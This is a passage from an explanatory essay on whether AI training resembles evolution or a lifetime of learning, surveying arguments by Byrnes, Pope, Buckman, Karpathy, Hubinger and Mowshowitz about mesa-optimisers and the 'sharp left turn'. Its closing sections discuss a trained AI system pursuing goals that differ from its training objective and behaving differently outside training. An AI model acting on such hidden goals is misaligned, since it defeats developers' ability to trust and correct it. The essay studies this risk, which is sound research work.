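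For each direction in the weights, researchers could measure how much deleting it reduces recall of particular facts and how much more data the model then needs to learn new tasks. If most directions affected mainly one or the other, that would suggest that facts and procedures differ in kind, whereas a smooth spread would suggest that they differ only in degree. Merullo and colleagues measured something like the first effect and Lee and colleagues something like the second, but in different models and with different interventions.

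## Whether training resembles evolution or a lifetime of learning

Training resembles the evolution of a species if it mostly builds learning mechanisms into a network's weights, and an animal's lifetime of learning if it mostly stores learned content in them. Researchers disagree about which comparison to use, and the choice affects what they expect of future AI systems.

The AI safety researcher Byrnes compares training to learning within a lifetime, and engineers' work to evolution, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). Pope (2023) takes much the same view in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The machine learning researcher Buckman compares training to evolution, and in-context learning to human learning, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*.

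*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, uses evolution more narrowly, as an example of a search that produces another optimiser. Byrnes considers the paper perhaps the most explicit discussion of the analogy. In the 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy tells Patel he thinks that pretraining, the long first stage of training on internet text, partly resembles evolution and partly resembles a lifetime of learning.

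| | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of learning in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| **Byrnes and Pope** | Engineers designing architectures and learning rules | Training the weights |
| **Buckman** | Training the weights | In-context learning |
| **Hubinger and colleagues** | Training the weights | Any search for good options that the trained network carries out |
| **Karpathy** | Pretraining, as a crude substitute | In-context learning, plus a way of moving its results into the weights |

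### Training as a lifetime of learning

Byrnes illustrates his mapping with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code that builds and trains the program, a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to what the trained program does.

CuriousApe11 (2023) makes a similar argument in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on an internet forum. Natural selection shapes the brain's architecture, initialisation and learning rule. Gradient descent is a learning rule, so its counterpart is the brain's learning rule rather than natural selection. Byrnes replied that this was basically right, but that other researchers, such as Steven Pinker, think more of the human mind is inborn and less is learned, which would mean that natural selection did more of what training does for a network.

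In the evolution analogy that Byrnes rejects, an automated outer search finds an inner program, the search does most of the design work, and the inner program is intelligent without further help from the search. He expects general AI to lack at least one of these three features, because people will probably write its learning algorithm. Similarly, engineers developed flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics and testing their designs, not by breeding machines over many generations.

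He also argues that automated search works best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand. Image classifiers meet both conditions, but learning algorithms take a long time to run and follow fairly simple principles. If a search has to test a million candidates and each test takes one second, as it might for a classifier, the search takes 12 days. The same search would take about 19,000 years on the same machine if each test required a week of training.

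Parts of this argument are out of date. Byrnes wrote in the days of GPT-3 that people had invented every learning algorithm anyone had heard of, but the search by Oh and colleagues has since found a reinforcement learning rule that beat several leading human designs. He also acknowledged that GPT-3 "sorta" learns within its layers, but doubted that this was the right kind of learning for general AI. His mapping still describes who designs most of a language model's training, but it is less useful for describing what the training produces, because the trained weights contain circuits, such as induction heads, that learn from new input.

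A person also keeps learning while thinking. Byrnes points out that what someone works out in the first five seconds of answering a question can be essential for the next five. An ordinary language model's weights don't change while it answers, so anything it works out has to remain in its context.

### Training as evolution

Buckman starts from four differences between training and human learning:

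- Training and use are separate phases for a network, but people learn all the time.
- A language model trains on several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees.
- People can learn a skill from an explanation or a few examples, whereas training a network on a new skill takes a large dataset.
- Training a network on one skill can ruin another, but people rarely lose a skill suddenly.

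All four become less puzzling if training corresponds to evolution. Evolution is slow, uses the experience of many ancestors and can lose abilities a species once had. A model learning in context, like a person, can pick up a new task from a few examples. Buckman also mentions that evolution and gradient descent are mathematically linked under particular assumptions.

These similarities mostly concern speed and the amount of data. Two processes can both be slow and need a lot of data without producing the same kind of thing. Buckman raises a similar objection himself. Language models have more parameters than the genome has information, and at the start of a session they can do far more than a newborn baby, so training may put more into the weights than evolution put into DNA.

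A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits, nearly 190 times the capacity of the human genome. The brain would hold about 90 times as much as the model, even at one bit per connection. The model is therefore roughly midway between a genome and a brain on a logarithmic scale, so size alone doesn't favour either analogy. One reader suggested to Buckman that the "real" model inside the weights is probably much smaller, but nobody has yet isolated this smaller model within a large one.

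In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues call the outer search the base optimiser. They call a system it produces a mesa-optimiser if that system itself searches for options that score well on some internal objective. In their example, natural selection is the base optimiser and a person who makes plans is the mesa-optimiser. The comparison doesn't depend on size. A learning mechanism doesn't have to be a mesa-optimiser. An induction head, for example, copies an answer instead of searching for one.

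### Pretraining as a bit of both

Karpathy is wary of comparing AI systems to animals because animals inherit so much. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, and he thinks evolution must have built in most of that ability. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate documents from the internet instead, which he calls "crappy evolution". This gives the models enough built-in knowledge and ability for further training to work.

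Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does two unrelated things. It stores knowledge, and it builds the circuits that a model uses for in-context learning and problem-solving. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it when a task differs from anything on the internet. For example, while he was writing an unusual program, coding models kept steering him toward a standard component that he had deliberately replaced.

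Karpathy compares what is in a language model's weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. Patel tried to measure the difference. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it has about 0.07 bits of weight storage per training token. It stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in its context, 35 million times as much.

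The arithmetic is right, but it compares storage space, not information learned. The model calculates those intermediate results from its weights and the tokens in the context, so they can't contain more information about the text than the text does. Identifying one token out of a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17 bits, so the context holds at most about 230 times as much information per token as the weights. This still fits Karpathy's comparison with a hazy memory.

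### Applying the four tests

The tests for telling mechanism from content give different verdicts on the two main mappings:

| Test | Training as a lifetime (Byrnes, Pope) | Training as evolution (Buckman) |
|---|---|---|
| **Location** | Fits partly. The learning rule is in the code and facts are in the weights, but so are learning circuits. | Fits partly. Learning circuits are in the weights and new information is in the context, but the weights also hold facts. |
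| **Inheritance** | Fits poorly. Engineers can copy trained weights into a successor, but no child inherits a trained brain. | Fits well if each session starts from the same weights and keeps nothing from the last one. |
| **Speed** | Fits. Code changes between training runs and weights change with every update. | Fits. Weights stay fixed during a session while the context grows with every token. |
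| **Function** | Fails for in-context learning, because training changes how the model uses new data. | Fails for stored facts, because they have little effect on how the model learns other things. |

Karpathy's view is the closest to the evidence from the functional test, since he expects to find both mechanisms and content in the weights. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a functional test the important one, but theirs is whether the network searches for options that serve a goal. Knowing where the weights are and how fast they change isn't enough to determine this.

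### Memory and continual learning

Buckman's mapping works best when a model keeps nothing from a session after it ends. In 2025, Karpathy said language models had no equivalent of what he thinks happens during sleep, when the brain moves some of the day's experience into lasting memory. He suggested that a model could review what had happened in a session, generate practice material from it and train a small set of weights for each user.

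Patel asked whether this ability might emerge if training rewarded success over many sessions. A model might then learn to write to an external memory or adjust its own weights. Karpathy wasn't convinced, since a model with an empty context always restarts from the same point.

The effect on the mappings depends on where a system keeps what it learns. If it writes notes that later sessions read, the notes accumulate while the weights stay the same. This is like a person leaving a diary for the next generation, so Buckman's mapping still holds, with culture added to it.

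Buckman's comparison of weights to a genome no longer holds if a system trains its weights during use, as in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026). What the model learns in its "lifetime" then changes its "genome", which would be Lamarckian inheritance. Byrnes's mapping fits such a system better, because learning continues after training, as it does in people.

Researchers also disagree about whether notes and long contexts could replace changes to the weights. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that continual learning is a separate barrier. In theory, a system could keep everything in its context, and he thinks better memory tools could imitate continual learning much more closely. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, considers the context far more limited than the weights. One argument for this view, from the comments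 on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is that nothing a person could see or hear in ten minutes would give them a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch.

An experiment could compare learning from context with learning through training. One copy of a model would get material about an unfamiliar field in its context, and another would be trained on the same material. If the trained copy then needed fewer examples than the other to learn more advanced topics in the field, changing the weights would have improved its learning in a way that the context did not.

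### Pope's argument about sudden gains

The "sharp left turn" is a scenario that the AI safety researcher Nate Soares described in 2022. An AI system's abilities suddenly improve across many fields, while whatever made it behave well fails to keep up. People often support this with the human case. Natural selection improved brains slowly, and then human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Perhaps training will similarly produce something that learns much faster than gradient descent. Pope thinks the comparison fails, for the following reasons:

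1. In most animals, death erases whatever each generation has learned, so only genes carry information forward.
2. Each brain takes about a billion learning steps for every step that evolution takes.
3. Culture allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned. This removed the bottleneck, so human abilities could grow quickly without a sudden improvement in the brain.
4. AI developers don't give an inner learner a billion times more steps than the outer loop and then delete what it has learned.
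5. The human case is therefore no evidence that AI abilities will jump.

Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. This gives 1.26 billion updates, close to his figure of 1.2 billion. He also assumes that culture keeps one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, which leaves 126,000, and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. At that rate, one generation of culture would equal about 2.5 million years of natural selection.

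The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that one brain update is equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more. If it were worth only a thousandth as much, the ratio would fall from 126,000 to 126. In a later reply, he describes the improvement as about nine orders of magnitude, which is the ratio before allowing for what culture loses. His own assumption about that loss reduces it to about five.

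Pope cites GPT-4 as evidence for the fourth premise. OpenAI predicted some aspects of its performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. It would take 1,000 of even the largest of these models to match the computation of the final run, and Pope doubts that all the tuning used that much. He also points to the finding that MAML works about as well with almost no inner loop.

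Developers usually train each major model from scratch, which looks like deleting the previous learner, but each model uses far more computation than the last. If each uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11 percent of the newest model's computation (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on), so reusing all that earlier computation would help only a little.

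This defence assumes Pope's mapping, in which training is the inner loop. In Buckman's mapping, the inner loop is learning from context. Suppose each weight update uses 500 texts of 8,000 tokens. The network then processes 4 million tokens per update, but has at most 8,000 tokens to learn from within any one text. There is still a gap between the loops, but it is much smaller than a billion.

The network also keeps some of what it learned from each text, because the gradient depends on the text's contents. A commenter on Pope's essay makes a similar point about models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Training can reinforce particular steps in the reasoning, whereas evolution can't encode an animal's experiences in its genes.

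### Whether culture explains the human case

Pope's first premise is too simple, because many animals pass on information without genes, as the crows did with their hostility to people in masks. Animals teach and imitate, and some leave their young a changed environment, as beavers do with dams.

Pope's figures imply that culture would match natural selection even if a generation kept only one part in 1.26 billion of what it learned. Crows live shorter lives, but even a modest tradition should be enough for their culture to overtake genetic evolution. Yet they haven't developed anything like human technology, which is a serious problem for Pope's explanation. Passing on knowledge can't be sufficient for that kind of development, though it may be necessary.

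Byrnes argues that progress requires producing and passing on ideas, selecting the better ones, and building further ideas on top of them. Pope explains how ideas are produced and passed on, but largely leaves out how they are selected and built upon. A chatbot that can absorb and repeat a great deal of human knowledge may still be unable to reject a mistake permanently and build on the correction. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models did not do this to any significant degree.

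A sudden gain could also come from a discovery. A species might be able to copy fire-making but go thousands of generations before anyone worked out how to do it. Its abilities would then jump even though its members had become no better at passing on knowledge. Culture can also act as a search process that runs across many people's brains and continues after those people die. Nobody knows enough about early human history to say how much each of these contributed, so Pope's third premise is less secure than his conclusion requires.

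### What evidence an analogy can supply

Pope's very broad conclusion is that if people understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, there is no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting AI progress. He compares the situation to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers could learn almost nothing from its exploding cars.

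Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, replies that if leading car companies really did use landmines, this would be valuable evidence about whether companies notice obvious dangers. He also argues that if human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and humans had consciously tried to spread their genes, people would surely worry less about AI, so what actually happened must be a reason to worry more.

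Pope replied that Soares's argument assumes the human jump was very likely if some general feature of optimisation causes such jumps, and very unlikely otherwise. Pope thinks the jump was nearly certain either way, given how evolution and culture work, so it isn't evidence for or against such a feature.

A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose someone gives the general feature a 20 percent chance of existing, and thinks that it would make the human jump certain:

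| Chance of the human jump without the general feature | Probability of the feature after seeing the jump |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71% |
| 82% | 23% |
| 100% | 20% |

The middle row is for someone who is 80 percent confident in Pope's explanation and otherwise uses the figure in the first row. For that person, the human case is weak evidence. Mowshowitz's thought experiment doesn't refute Pope if the imagined world is practically impossible, but the uncertainty about culture makes it hard to be so sure. The human case therefore seems to provide little evidence rather than none.

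They also disagree about how closely an AI system would have to resemble the human case. Pope says that to repeat it, a developer would have to deliberately create an obvious inner optimiser, give it about a billion times more optimisation power than the outer one, and let it run unsupervised. Mowshowitz asks why it would need a billion times more power, since an inner learner that was better at the relevant tasks might be enough. He also doesn't see why it would have to be deliberate or obvious. Pope's list describes only what it would take for the same causes to produce a sudden gain, though Mowshowitz's objections are good ones if the list is read as a set of requirements for any sudden gain.

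### Other routes to sudden gains

Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, since AI systems might speed up AI research or gather their own new training data, for example by running biology experiments. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study as they happen. Mowshowitz thinks both processes closely resemble people working out how to teach each other and creating material to learn from. He argues that if many copies of a system could do research at human level but much faster, progress could speed up by orders of magnitude, even if this took a few years.

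Byrnes is more concerned with autonomous learning, in which a system keeps improving without new material from people. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, became better than any human within days. Mathematicians can also learn a lot in a month with only pens and paper. If a general AI system could reliably learn this way, its abilities might grow quickly in many fields at once.

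Pope replies that a system can improve this way only if it is better at judging answers than at producing them. Suppose a model gets 20 percent of problems right, and a checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. About 69 percent of the accepted answers are right, so training on them should help. But if the checker always accepts a certain kind of mistake, that mistake can persist through every round.

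Games and formal proofs have nearly perfect ways to check results, while military strategy and philosophy do not. Byrnes thinks Pope underestimates how far judgement can improve without such checks. Mathematicians developed most of their subject without proof-checking software, and people who spend a long time on mathematics get better at recognising promising ideas.

In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, one participant argues that a person with a week to think of a good AI experiment would do much better if they could choose what to read and when to stop and think than if they had to read random papers at one word per second. Another participant agrees about people, but argues that AI systems at the time still learned more efficiently from predicting text, and expects autonomous learning to improve gradually, like other techniques. They disagree about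 how quickly one technique will improve, which can't be settled by comparing training to either evolution or a lifetime of learning.

### Whether trained goals match the training objective

The other half of Soares's argument concerns goals. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but people use contraception and mostly don't try to maximise their number of descendants. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the objective of the mesa-optimiser (people) differs from that of the base optimiser (natural selection). A trained AI system might likewise perform well during training while pursuing a goal that makes it behave differently elsewhere.

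Pope objects that each brain starts learning afresh, and modern brains learned from modern experiences. Ancient and modern people therefore resemble two networks trained on different data, not one trained network that meets unfamiliar inputs. Mowshowitz finds this no more reassuring, because if goals depend so much on the details of training, developers could change them by accident whenever they change their data or methods.

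Natural selection also couldn't select for caring about genetic fitness in early humans, because they had no concept of it and so couldn't differ in how much they cared. Training may not have this limitation. A language model's training data can describe its developers' aims, so the model can learn to represent them, but it won't necessarily adopt them.

Comparing training to a human lifetime doesn't remove the problem either. The closest counterpart of the training objective is the brain's reward signal, and people don't simply maximise that. Many would refuse a drug that guaranteed endless pleasure if taking it meant their child would die. In his answer to CuriousApe11, Byrnes says that a system trained with a particular reward won't necessarily have the explicit goal of maximising it. He considers evolution a good example of this, but thinks others would work just as well.

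Pope suggests getting evidence from AI systems directly. He lists eight techniques for making models behave as intended and eleven recent advances in capability, which gives 88 possible pairs. Researchers could apply both parts of a pair to a model and measure whether the advance makes the technique less effective. Pope expects some interference but nothing that ordinary engineering couldn't fix. Mowshowitz replies that good results would be only limited evidence about much more capable systems, where he worries the techniques will fail.
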